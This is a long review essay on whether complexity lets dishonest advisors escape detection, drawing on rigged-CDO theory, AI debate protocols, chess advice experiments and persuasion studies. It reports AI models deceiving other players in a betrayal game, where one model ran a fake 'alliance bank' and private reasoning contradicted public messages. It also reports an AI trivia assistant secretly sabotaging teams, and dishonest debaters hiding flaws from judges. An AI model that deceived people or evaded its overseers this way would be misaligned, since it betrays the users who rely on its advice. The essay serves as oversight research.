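| Many CDOs, to buyers who can rule out tampering | 2.34% |
| Many CDOs, to buyers who cannot | 8.54% |

A seller who sold nothing would lose 9%, so the market almost collapses when buyers cannot check for tampering. The last two figures depend on assumed ranges for the value of the CDOs, with this seller's CDOs at the top of the range. If they were in the middle, the last figure would be about 7.5%, which is still worse than selling the loans without a CDO.

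The seller bears the loss because buyers expect tampering and pay less. This includes honest sellers, who have no known short proof that a graph contains no dense cluster. Honest and dishonest sellers look the same to buyers, as in the door game with the trap, but here the cause is the difficulty of checking rather than the stakes.

In the simplest version of the model, a buyer can find the tampering after the losses. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, which almost never happens in a large good class, so the buyer can identify the lemons and count how many the seller put in each CDO. Arora and colleagues then considered classes whose default rates overlap, with good classes anywhere between 20% and 80% and bad ones between 50% and 80%. Half of the good classes then look like bad ones. For a related model, they proved that rigged CDOs that are hard to find before the losses can remain hard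 to find afterwards. A buyer in that model may be able to tell that the graph as a whole is not random, but cannot work out which CDOs the seller rigged. In their slides about this work, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, they remark that the buyer seems to have no way to prove the cheating in court.

Extra layers make the problem worse. Banks also sold CDOs made of other CDOs. In one version of the model, tampering can destroy almost all the value of such a product, while a buyer who could rule out tampering would lose almost nothing to the lemons. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* reports a similar pattern for options to buy or sell other options. In one formulation, the difficulty of pricing them grows exponentially with the number of layers.

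It is uncertain whether any of this applied to the CDOs that banks sold. In a comment on CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, the reader Keith Irwin objected that a problem that becomes intractable as it grows can still be manageable at the sizes that occur in practice. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that he and his co-authors had not thoroughly studied real products. He added that people relied on simple simulations, which would miss a planted cluster anyway. Buyers may therefore have been exposed to tampering that a better algorithm could have caught.

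### A structure that leaves nowhere to hide

Restricting how sellers build CDOs can remove most of the advantage of tampering. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposed that every seller use one particular graph. A regulator might require it, or a seller might adopt it to attract buyers. The seller still decides which class of loans goes in which position, but no longer decides how the positions connect to the CDOs.

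Checking an arbitrary graph for dense clusters seems hard, but mathematicians can construct certain graphs that provably contain none. In these *expander graphs*, any small group of classes appears in nearly as many different CDOs as possible. Wherever the seller puts the lemons, most of the CDOs that receive any will receive only one, so rearranging the lemons changes little. Suppose each class appears in d CDOs, and every small group of classes appears in at least d − Δ different CDOs per class. Zuckerman proved that a seller who places the lemons cleverly can then shift at most about 2Δ/d as much value as the simplest upper limit would allow, which is a tenth if d is 100 and Δ is 5.

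The buyer only has to confirm that the seller used the right graph, and does not have to find the lemons. The lemons still reduce what the CDOs are worth, but the seller can do little extra harm by clustering them. Zuckerman's proof is also more realistic than the model it responds to, because it covers loans whose defaults depend on a shared cause, such as a recession.

However, the graphs that Zuckerman could construct explicitly require an enormous market. If each class appears in 100 CDOs, the formula gives no useful guarantee against even one lemon until there are at least 160,000 CDOs. Most random graphs are better expanders, but no one knows a quick way to certify that a particular one is. Zuckerman also left open whether the method extends to CDOs made out of CDOs. The result proves that a quick check can defeat this kind of tampering, but a bank could not simply adopt the design.

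### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An advisee who cannot check a long argument might hire a second advisor to attack it. AI researchers have studied a version of this called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge who could not answer it alone. One debater breaks an argument into steps, and the other picks a step to dispute. The first then breaks that step down further, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check. The debate follows a single path to one end point, even if the argument has thousands of them.

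*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it matters that a debate follows only one path. Reasoning that is short enough for an AI system to produce may become impossibly long when written out in steps that a person can judge. But for the debate to follow only one path, the honest debater has to know which path leads to the error.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this problem *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution to it.

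Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 39,888,977 is prime and divides the argument into 100 steps, each asserting that no number in a certain range divides it. Some tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater can know that the claim is false without knowing which step is false. If the honest debater picks a step at random, the chance of picking the false one is about 1 in 100. A computer could factor this number instantly, but no published method could factor a well-chosen 1,000-digit number in a reasonable time.

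If the judge rejected all arguments of this kind, they would catch the dishonest debater but also raise a false alarm against an honest one. If the number really were prime, an honest debater might offer the same 100 steps, and every one of them would be true.

In 2025, computer scientists proposed *prover–estimator debate*, in which nobody has to locate the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into steps, and an estimator estimates the probability that each step is true. The prover then picks a step and argues that its estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that step until they reach a claim a person can judge. In the example, the estimator knows that one range contains a factor but not which, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it cannot reliably beat those estimates. But 100 steps at 99% leave one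 expected error, and the prover's conclusion requires none, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the error.

Under this protocol, an honest debater can provably win with about as much computing power as the opponent, provided that the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not overturn the conclusion. Ten independent pieces of evidence might meet this condition, while a chain of 100 steps that must all hold does not. The protocol protects the judge from some deceptions, but as a result a true claim can fail if the only argument for it is a long, fragile chain. The proof also concerns idealized debaters, so experiments are needed to show how well people judge real debates.

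### Size and the cost of checking

Finding the factors of 39,888,977 by hand could take thousands of divisions, but confirming the answer, 7,019 × 5,683, takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call a short proof like this a *certificate*. Checking a recommendation can therefore take far less work than the upper limit set by the number of paths, b^d.

The CDOs also show that size alone does not make tampering hard to detect. With 200 lemon classes there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ groups to search, yet counting shared classes exposed the tampering. In Zuckerman's market, the buyer only has to compare one graph with another, however large the market is. The lack of an easy check protects a dishonest seller, so the explanation is the difficulty of verification rather than complexity itself.

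A certificate may exist for only one side of a question. If a former employee of the bank named the rigged CDOs and the lemon classes in them, a buyer could count the lines between them and show that the pattern was no accident. An honest bank has no similar list to prove its innocence. Advice is often like this. Nobody can check every way a pension transfer might turn out, but one bank statement can reveal a secret commission.

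Ambiguity is harder to remedy with a short proof, because experts disagree about what would count as one. Better tools for checking should therefore help more with branching than with ambiguity. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of options the same and varying whether the advisor can supply a short proof. The advisee has reason to suspect an advisor who refuses to give a proof that honest advisors could easily supply. But if no such proof exists, honest advisors will fail to provide one as often as dishonest advisors.

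## Experiments with chess and other games

Chess suits this question because a computer can score a recommended move without any information about the advisor. With best play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so a move either keeps the best available result or leads to a worse one. For endings with up to six pieces, computers have worked backwards from checkmate and stored the exact result of each position in databases called *tablebases*. With more pieces, chess programs called *engines* can only estimate the result, but they play far better than any person.

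Chess ratings also measure the skill gap between players. The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91, and one rated 700 points above about 0.98.

Chess mainly tests branching, one of the three kinds of complexity. It has little ambiguity, because each move has a definite value even when nobody at the board can work it out. Its rules involve no chance, but opponents' mistakes add some volatility. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied millions of endings in which a player had a winning move. Players who failed to play a winning move still won 31% of the time, while those who played one won 74% of the time. An advisee who judged a recommendation by the result of the game would therefore mistake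 many bad moves for good ones and some good moves for bad ones.

### Friendly and hostile chess advisors

Besides the door game, Miller and colleagues proposed an experiment in which an AI advisor, or *oracle*, sends messages to a chess player during a game. A friendly oracle wants the player to win, and an *anti-aligned* one wants the player to lose. The player knows the chance of getting each kind but not which one is sending the messages. Anti-aligned oracles are common enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it, so the player can gain only by telling good advice from bad.

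The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. Researchers could then see whether the advice had any effect. They could also vary the share of friendly oracles to find when the player stops listening. Miller and colleagues would consider it worse news if players ignored every oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if the cutoff were 20%.

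A hostile oracle cannot recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. Miller and colleagues predicted that it would steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good and the damage appears only a few moves later. To do this, the oracle would have to learn how people judge moves as well as how to play chess. The plan could fail if the player notices the flaw in time, or if the good advice that earned the player's trust produces a position so strong that the player wins without further help.

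The best move sometimes looks bizarre to a person, so even a friendly oracle may need to find strong moves that also look strong. It also has no special way to prove its good intentions, since a hostile oracle can send any message that a friendly one can.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, a chess player who goes by Zane organised two similar games, with people as the advisors. In each game, a weaker player faced a computer opponent and received advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weaker player to lose. Zane described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023).

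The advisee in that game, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisors were rated around 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest advisor. The deceivers, Adam and Aphyer, recommended good moves at first to avoid being identified.

In the middle of the game, Zane strongly urged Alex to exchange pieces, which would have simplified the position. Aphyer objected that this would help the computer bring out its queen, and Alex took Aphyer's advice. Soon afterwards, Adam suggested a pawn move that was a serious mistake. Zane had overlooked the computer's reply and raised little objection.

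Zane then recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, who was trying to deceive Alex, privately thought it was the best move, but warned that the queen might get trapped and suggested that Zane was trying to help the opponent. Alex chose a quieter move. The players later checked the game with an engine and found that the warning Aphyer had made up was correct. Aphyer had accidentally steered Alex away from a move that might have lost the game.

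Near the end, Zane proposed a pawn push that would have led to a simple, winning position. It looked like a sacrifice, everyone was suspicious of it, and Alex played something else but still won. By then Adam had confessed, so Alex only had to choose between Zane and Aphyer, and thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest one.

Alex had concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisors, and had avoided positions that looked risky even when the advisors strongly recommended them. The game is only weak evidence that someone can spot bad advice without identifying the dishonest advisor, because Alex received little bad advice. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he had much chance to do so.

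The second advisee, Max, was new to chess. His advisors had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com, where ratings tend to be higher than tournament ratings. Max had trouble with the advisors' notation and once moved the wrong pawn because of it. Conor, the honest advisor, strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the deceivers, Blake and Henri, and moved a knight instead. Five moves later, Blake suggested capturing a rook with the knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. The computer captured his queen and checkmated him eleven moves later.

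After losing, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had not realised that there were two deceivers, but when the organiser told him, he correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Alex had won despite trusting a dishonest advisor. However, Max judged the advisors only after the game, when the lost queen was already strong evidence against Blake.

The larger skill gap seems to have helped the deceivers in Max's game. The advisors could not usefully discuss more than the next move or two with him, so they argued about general strategy. Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions in those terms.

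Two games prove very little, because one win and one loss would be the most likely result if advisees had an even chance of winning whatever their advisors did. Neither advisee played a comparison game with three honest advisors, and nobody varied how complex the positions were. The skill gaps were also small compared with the gap between a person and a modern engine, which can have a rating of around 3500. The advisors made mistakes, and the deceivers could not reliably tell which moves would do harm.

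### What makes a move hard to judge

A better test would use many separate positions and ask people to judge one recommended move in each. Salant and Spenkuch ran an experiment much like this, but without an advisor. They showed 3,966 online chess players up to 25 endgame positions each, with one move highlighted in each position, and asked whether that move was winning, drawing or losing. The three types of move were equally likely.

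Salant and Spenkuch measured a move's complexity in two ways. *Depth* is the number of moves until checkmate if the winning side forces it as quickly as possible and the losing side delays it as long as possible. *Width* is the number of replies the opponent has. Depth and width correspond roughly to d and b in b^d, the number of paths someone would have to check.

Participants misjudged 37% of the moves, compared with the 67% expected from guessing. Increasing depth by one standard deviation, or about 14 moves, raised the error rate by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in width, or about five replies. The effect of depth was even larger when Salant and Spenkuch compared different moves by the same piece in the same position, so it did not arise merely because some positions were harder overall.

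They also analysed 227 million choices that about 237,000 experienced players made in real games. When a winning move was one standard deviation deeper, players were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose it. When a losing move was deeper, they were about 0.2 points more likely to choose it, from an average of less than 0.5%. Lower sensitivity would produce both effects. If complexity had only made players more cautious, they would have avoided complex losing moves too.

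In earlier work with these data, Salant and Spenkuch found no evidence that players chose worse when they had more moves to choose from, after adjusting for the quality of the moves. In chess at least, working out the consequences of one move far ahead seems to be harder than choosing among many moves.

The players also seemed to *satisfice*, that is, to take the first move that looked good enough instead of comparing all the moves they considered. Salant and Spenkuch point out that this gives sellers a reason to present good products simply and bad ones in a complicated way. An advisor has a similar incentive. Zane and Conor both urged exchanges that would have simplified the game, and both times the advisee followed a deceiver instead. But a preference for simplicity is at best weak evidence of honesty, because a deceiver who knows that advisees look for it can imitate it.

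Danger and depth are different properties of a position. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan measured danger by a position's *blunder potential*, β, which is the share of legal moves that throw away a win or a draw. They used tablebases to check 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players. A simple formula came close to the blunder rates they observed:

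blunder rate = β / [c − (c − 1)β]

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. The formula gives these approximate rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Top players blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 80% | 21% | 4% |
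| 90% | 38% | 8% |

The danger of a position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Increasing blunder potential by 0.2 raised the amateurs' blunder rate more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when blunder potential was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders in a sample where half the decisions were blunders. It was right 73% of the time using only blunder potential, 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time left on the clock.

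Skill still mattered, but in a few common positions stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent more time on a move blundered more, presumably because they slowed down when they were unsure. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), another study of chess games, found that longer thinking was more strongly associated with poor moves in complex positions.

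One finding by Anderson and colleagues partly supports the prediction about hostile oracles. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when the reply that punished the blunder was hard for the opponent to find. A mistake is harder to see when its refutation is hard to find, and a hostile advisor could choose mistakes of that kind. But in positions with only one possible blunder, players blundered less often when the punishing reply was hard to find, and they could not explain why.

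People can sometimes recognize dangerous positions. When 720 participants saw pairs of positions and chose the one in which a player had blundered, they were right 69% of the time, while the program was right 79% of the time. An advisee may therefore be able to follow Alex's policy of avoiding dangerous positions, even without knowing which advisor is creating them.

### Ignored advice and undetected cheats

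Advisees who ignore all advice avoid the bad advice but also lose the good. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, measured this loss with 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon. For each of 20 positions, the players chose one of four answers about which side was ahead and by how much. They then saw another player's answers and could change their own. The two advisers were an International Master, who got 75% of the positions right, and a casual player, who got only 15% right.

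About half of the participants knew which adviser's answers they were seeing. The others knew only that the two advisers were equally likely, and Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell the good advice from the bad. When these participants disagreed with the adviser, the weaker half kept their own answer 64% of the time and the stronger half 80% of the time.

Even participants who knew the advice came from the master kept their own answer in about half of their disagreements. Across both groups, the master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points. Bouacida and colleagues estimated that a simple rule for when to follow advice would have added another 22 points for the stronger players and 30 for the weaker ones.

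The difficulty of the position had no significant effect on whether participants followed the advice. This is some evidence against the idea that people defer more to advisers when a problem is hard, but it comes from only 20 positions. Both advisers were also trying to be right, so any bad advice they gave was mistaken rather than deceptive.

David Smerdon, a chess grandmaster and economist, tested whether players can tell when an opponent is cheating. Pedro Pinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters* reports that Smerdon ran a tournament for eight players and secretly gave some of them engine suggestions at critical moments. Players could later bet points that an opponent had cheated, and 69% of these accusations were correct. Smerdon compared this with 50% for guessing, but guesses would be right half the time only if about half of the possible accusations were true.

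In a larger test, more than 4,000 people looked at seven games and said whether anyone had cheated. They were right about 54% of the time, and those with more than ten years' experience were right 58% of the time. Everyone could see an engine's evaluation after each move, but this did little to help them detect cheating, probably because honest players also find strong moves. An advisee with an engine would have the same trouble detecting a hostile advisor who mostly recommended good moves, although the engine would still help the advisee reject the bad ones.

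In the tournament, neither the rating gap nor the number of engine moves a cheat used made opponents more suspicious. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent had cheated. If clients behave similarly, they will suspect their advisors after losses and trust them after gains, an unreliable way to judge advisors when outcomes are volatile. Suspicion was also harmful in itself, since players who thought they had faced a cheat played worse for the rest of the tournament.

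### Games of alliance and betrayal

Chess cheats hide what they are doing, but they do not have to persuade anyone. The game So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, depends on persuasion. Players form alliances to survive and must eventually betray their allies to win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports 146 games among AI models, followed by games between one person and three AI players.

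The games between AI models had three levels of complexity. Games with three chips lasted about 17 turns, and games with seven chips lasted about 55. With four players, each would win 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Wins against AI, 3 chips | Wins against AI, 5 chips | Wins against AI, 7 chips | Wins in games with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% | 2.1% |
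| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 3.5% |

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* attributes Gemini's success in long games to manipulation that builds up over time. Gemini would offer to keep another player's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promise to return them, and then announce that the bank had closed. In 107 cases across the AI games, a model's private reasoning contradicted what it told the other players.

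These win rates don't show whether the other players recognised the deception, which nobody measured. A player can see a betrayal coming and still be unable to stop it. Longer games also depend less on luck and more on planning, so Gemini might have won more of them just by playing better. The results are consistent with complexity helping a deceiver, but they don't separate the effect of deception from that of skill.

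In the games with people, the 605 who finished a game won 88.4% of the time, but this does not mean they detected 88.4% of the lies. The study attributes their success mainly to fighting among the AI players, which aimed 86% of their eliminations at one another. Random targeting with all four players still in the game would have made this about 67%. People won between 86.5% and 91.2% of games across all game lengths, so there is no sign that longer games helped the AI players against them.

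Only about a tenth of the sessions ended in a completed game, which could have inflated the human win rate if people quit when they were losing. The study argues that they did not, because the AI players had already eliminated the person in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But people left 98% of those games before anyone had been eliminated, and some may have been losing when they left. The AI players were models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small or fast, so stronger systems might do better.

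*Hidden in Plain Text*, a study of the party game Mafia, measured detection by an AI model rather than a person. In Mafia, a few players secretly conspire to eliminate the others, who try to identify them. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of 35 games between GPT-4o players and 28 games between people, and name two suspects in each. It correctly named at least one conspirator in 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones.

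Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived better than people, but the evidence is thin. The AI games had more players on average, so guessing would have succeeded slightly less often in them. Allowing for that shrinks the gap between the AI and human games to about four percentage points, which chance could easily produce with so few games.

The detector's success rate rose as the games went on, from 31% after one day of play to 69% after three in the AI games, and from 46% to 74% in the human games. Longer play gave the detector more conversation and votes to compare. A longer game is more complex in some ways, but it can also make a liar easier to catch, as the rival view in the opening section predicts.

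In Mafia, everyone knows that conspirators are present. Lies are harder to find when most messages are honest, as they are in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move their armies. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues published the messages from 12 Diplomacy games, labelled to show which ones the senders meant as lies and which ones the recipients believed. In one of the lies, the player controlling Italy assured another player that all of Italy's messages had been true. The collection has since become a standard test for lie-detection software. *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes one such program, reports that the collection contains 17,289 messages, about 4.5% of them lies.

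Lies that resemble bad advice are rarer still. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deceptive proposals in the same games, found that fewer than 1.7% of the messages were lies about moves. Suppose a player, like the even-handed advisee in the opening section, caught 69% of these lies and wrongly doubted 31% of the other messages. In 1,000 messages, the player would catch about 12 lies and doubt about 305 honest messages. Doubting that many messages would make it hard to keep any allies, so believing nearly everything may be better, even though the player would then miss most lies.

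### A hostile assistant in a trivia team

An advisee who sees the right answer after every decision should be well placed to notice bad advice. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied 25 teams of three university students, who answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant's help. After each question, the teams learned the correct answer and their score. The assistant gave ordinary help for the first ten questions, then secretly began trying to lower the team's score.

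Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of the hostile assistant. Average scores fell with both, but only one drop was statistically significant. The teams gradually gave less weight to the assistant's answers, but only after it had done most of the harm to their scores. The study included no honest assistant that made as many mistakes, so the students may have noticed only that the answers were wrong, not that the assistant was working against them.

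Trivia questions have one clear answer and little branching, so complexity cannot explain why the teams reacted late. A more likely reason is that they had found the assistant fairly reliable early on. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the harm could be greater where feedback is slow or missing, as it is for someone who has just transferred a pension.

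## Experiments with human advisors and sellers

Whether a company will do well next year is a vaguer question than which chess move to play, and an honest advisor could defend several answers. Economists have studied questions like this in experiments with volunteers as advisors and small sums of money at stake. Most of these experiments measure how much advice changes people's beliefs, and few test whether people noticed that the advisor was working against them.

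### Ten years of company results

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory that people accept whichever story best fits the facts. Advisors and investors saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, between the end of year 2 and the end of year 8, and that its yearly chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it.

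The investor had to estimate the current chance of success. The advisor sent a story with three parts: the date the chance of success changed, the chance before that date and the chance after it. Only the last part affected anyone's pay, and the first two served to make it believable.

Suppose the company failed in years 1, 4 and 9 and succeeded in the other seven. The best-fitting story puts the change after year 4 and the current chance of success at 83%. An advisor who wants a low estimate could say that the change came after year 8 and the current chance is 50%. The ten results are about two-thirds as likely under this story as under the best one, so the advisor's story is hard to dismiss. A record of five failures followed by five successes would be much less ambiguous, because no story with a current chance of 50% would make it more than about 3% as likely as the best story does.

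Each participant could win a bonus of £3.75. An investor's chance of winning it was 1 − e², where e is the error in the investor's estimate, so an estimate 20 percentage points off gave a 96% chance. A third of the advisors were also most likely to win if the estimate was accurate. Another third were more likely to win the higher it was, and the rest were more likely to win the lower it was. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of advisor they had, and they received no feedback during the ten rounds.

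In the first version, 180 advisors knew the true figures and advised 180 investors. Investors whose advisor wanted a high estimate gave estimates 5.1 percentage points higher than those whose advisor wanted accuracy, and investors whose advisor wanted a low estimate gave estimates 6.4 points lower. In the second version, with another 360 people, the advisors knew no more than the investors, and the investors knew this. Estimates still shifted by 4.0 points upward and 5.6 points downward. The two versions differed in other details, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the second version shows that advisors can mislead people just by interpreting facts that everyone can see.

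The second group of participants then played a version in which investors chose between a human advisor's story and a computer's, without knowing which was which. In the first round, the computer's story was the exact truth, and investors chose the human's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A third of the human advisors wanted the investor to choose accurately, so the 49% is not the rate at which lies beat the truth.

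In the later rounds, the computer always gave the true current chance of success, but its supporting details either fitted the record well or were random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's details fitted well, a much smaller effect than the theory predicts.

The advisors seemed to understand this. When the computer's story fit the record better, their stories did too, and advisors with a conflict of interest exaggerated less. An honest rival can therefore restrain a dishonest advisor somewhat, even if the client cannot tell which of them is honest.

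The small stakes may have made investors careless. An investor with a self-interested advisor was off by about 15 points on average, but an error of that size reduced the expected bonus by only about 8p. By contrast, an advisor who wanted a high estimate gained about 21p by raising it from 50% to 56%. Someone deciding about a pension has much more reason to think carefully.

### Three protections that did little

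Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 new participants. They told investors what their advisor stood to gain, asked investors to interpret the record before hearing the advisor's story, or hid the record from the advisor, who then could not tailor a story to it. With self-interested advisors, the average error fell by 0.7 points with the first method, rose by 0.5 points with the second and fell by 0.1 points with the third. None of these changes was statistically significant.

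Telling investors about the conflict reduced the advisors' influence. But about 30% of the stories from self-interested advisors were true, and investors could not easily tell which ones. Compared with investors who did not know about the conflict, those who knew made errors about 1.6 points smaller when the advisor had lied, but about 2.4 points larger when the advisor had told the truth. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, although the increase with truthful advisors was not significant on its own. The suspicious advisee in the opening section faced a similar tradeoff, catching more dishonest advisors only by accusing more honest ones.

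The failure of the third protection is more surprising, since according to the theory, stories persuade because they are tailored to the record. But these advisors knew the true figures, so they could still guess roughly what the record looked like.

In a further experiment, 360 investors received earlier advisors' claims about the current chance of success, either with or without the supporting details. On average, the details made no difference to how closely investors followed the claim. Investors moved about 0.8 points closer to the claim when the details fitted the record as well as possible, and about 3 points further away when the details fitted it worst. Asking an advisor to explain a recommendation therefore gives little protection against a skilled liar, although it may expose one whose details fit the record badly.

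Barron and Fries generated the records at random and did not deliberately vary how ambiguous they were. Some records were still more ambiguous than others, so the data could show whether advisors had more influence when the records were more ambiguous. However, a shift in an investor's estimate does not show whether the investor suspected the advisor, because an investor may suspect a lie and still not know how far to correct for it.

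Barron and Fries registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, in 2025 with 720 participants. One group would see a warning that advisors with a conflict of interest may slant their messages. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in persuasion from 4.8 points to 2.1, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026), a trial registered at the University of California San Diego, is studying how an advisor's extra knowledge and choice of story work together.

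### Vague statements instead of lies

An advisor can also make a clear fact ambiguous by describing it vaguely. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied this with a game in which two players, a leader and a follower, decide whether to contribute to a joint project. The project's value may be low, intermediate or high, and only the leader knows which. The follower sees the leader's decision before choosing.

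The leader has a reason to hide an intermediate value. Suppose that at this value each player gets 2.25 if both contribute and 1 if neither does, but a follower who lets the leader contribute alone gets 2.5. A follower who knew the value would not contribute. When the value is high, each player does best by contributing, whatever the other does, so a leader who says "high" and contributes can expect the follower to contribute too.

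When leaders had to name a single value, they often lied that an intermediate value was high. When they could also say "intermediate or high", or say nothing, they lied significantly less and often gave these vague answers instead. But they usually said so plainly when the value was high, so a vague answer from a leader who contributed was a strong sign that the value was only intermediate. Followers did not make this inference and kept contributing.

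Followers contributed about as often in both versions, and also in a version with no messages, so they seem to have copied what the leader did and ignored the messages. The result therefore does not show that vagueness deceives people better than lying does. But vagueness did protect the leader, because anyone who later compared the messages with the true values would have found fewer false statements. An adviser who tells a client that a pension transfer "could suit someone in your position" has similar protection against a regulator.

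The deception in this game was also fairly benign. Before anyone knows the project's value, both players can expect to earn more if the leader hides an intermediate value than if the truth stops them from cooperating. Followers might read messages more carefully if they expected the leader to take their money.

### True reports that take work to read

None of these experiments tests branching. The closest, *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022), varies how much work it takes to read a report. One participant knew a secret number and had to report it truthfully to another, who then guessed it. The reporter earned more if the guess was high, while the guesser earned more if it was accurate.

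The person reporting could choose how complex to make the report. A secret number of 3 might appear as 3, or as a string such as 8, −5, 6, −9, 3, which the other person had to add up in limited time. Those reporting chose complex reports more than half the time. This was profitable because the people guessing made systematic mistakes. Jin and colleagues suggest that the guessers may not have realised why someone would choose a complex report, or may have been too confident that they could work out the number.

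Someone with a high number gains by showing it plainly, so the person guessing could have taken a long string as a sign of a low number without doing any arithmetic. Participants apparently made too little use of this clue, much as the followers in the project game overlooked what a vague answer implied. In both games, the form of the message was evidence about the sender's motive that the recipient could have used without checking the content.

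The clue works because the complexity was unnecessary. Padding is harder to recognise when the subject already requires a lot of detail. Even an honest adviser explaining a pension transfer must discuss inflation, tax and life expectancy, so a long explanation would be little evidence of dishonesty.

The secret number had only one correct value, so ambiguity cannot explain the mistakes. This supports the rival explanation that the effort of checking advice protects a dishonest advisor, whatever kind of complexity makes checking hard. However, the experiment did not test whether people can detect deception, because nobody had to decide whether the person reporting was honest.

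### Do people rely on advice more when a task is hard?

Difficulty could also help a dishonest advisor without making the advisor harder to detect, because bad advice does more damage if people follow advice more closely on hard tasks. In two studies published in 2007, Francesca Gino and Don Moore asked people to estimate things such as a person's weight from a photograph. Participants relied too much on advice when the task was difficult and too little when it was easy, whether they received the advice automatically or had to ask for it.

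This finding is now doubtful. Moore discusses it in Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, part of a project in which Gino's co-authors report where the data came from. He believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and says he never had the raw files. He links to a replication that failed to confirm the results, and writes that he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

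Bouacida and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in their small chess experiment either. There is therefore little reliable evidence that people defer more to human advisors when a task is harder.

### Advisors whose intentions change

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied volatility by changing an advisor's reliability during an experiment. In a 2014 study by Andreea Diaconescu and colleagues, 16 pairs of volunteers played a game in which one person predicted the outcome of a lottery and the other gave advice. The player saw a pie chart showing the odds. The advisor had better but still imperfect information, so even honest advice could be wrong. The advisor also had an incentive that sometimes favoured helping the player and sometimes misleading them, so an advisor who had been helpful could start misleading the player without warning.

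A simple model of learning shows what the player has to do. After each piece of advice, the player updates an estimate of how often the advisor is right:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, determines how much the latest result counts.

Players with a higher α detect a betrayal sooner but are also more likely to lose faith in an honest advisor. Suppose an advisor has been right 80% of the time and then turns hostile, so that only 20% of the advice is right. A player whose α is 0.1 needs about seven more pieces of advice, on average, before the estimate of the advisor's accuracy falls below 50%. A player whose α is 0.3 needs about two. But if the advisor were still honest, two errors in a row would also push the faster learner's estimate below 50%, and the chance that the next two recommendations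 are both wrong is 4%. The slower learner would need five errors in a row, and the chance that the next five are all wrong is about 0.03%.

A better learner would change α as circumstances change. Diaconescu and colleagues used a model with three levels, in which the player estimates whether the current advice is right, how reliable the advisor tends to be, and how quickly that reliability is changing. If the advisor seems unstable, recent results count for more. This model explained the players' choices better than simpler models did. Players also relied more on their estimate of the advisor when they believed the advisor's intentions were stable.

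The model's estimates also predicted how helpful players said their advisor had been and what strategy the advisors reported using. This suggests the players had some idea of their advisors' intentions. But the study had no comparison group of advisors who were always honest but whose accuracy fell at the same times, so the players may have noticed a run of bad advice and inferred the motive from it.

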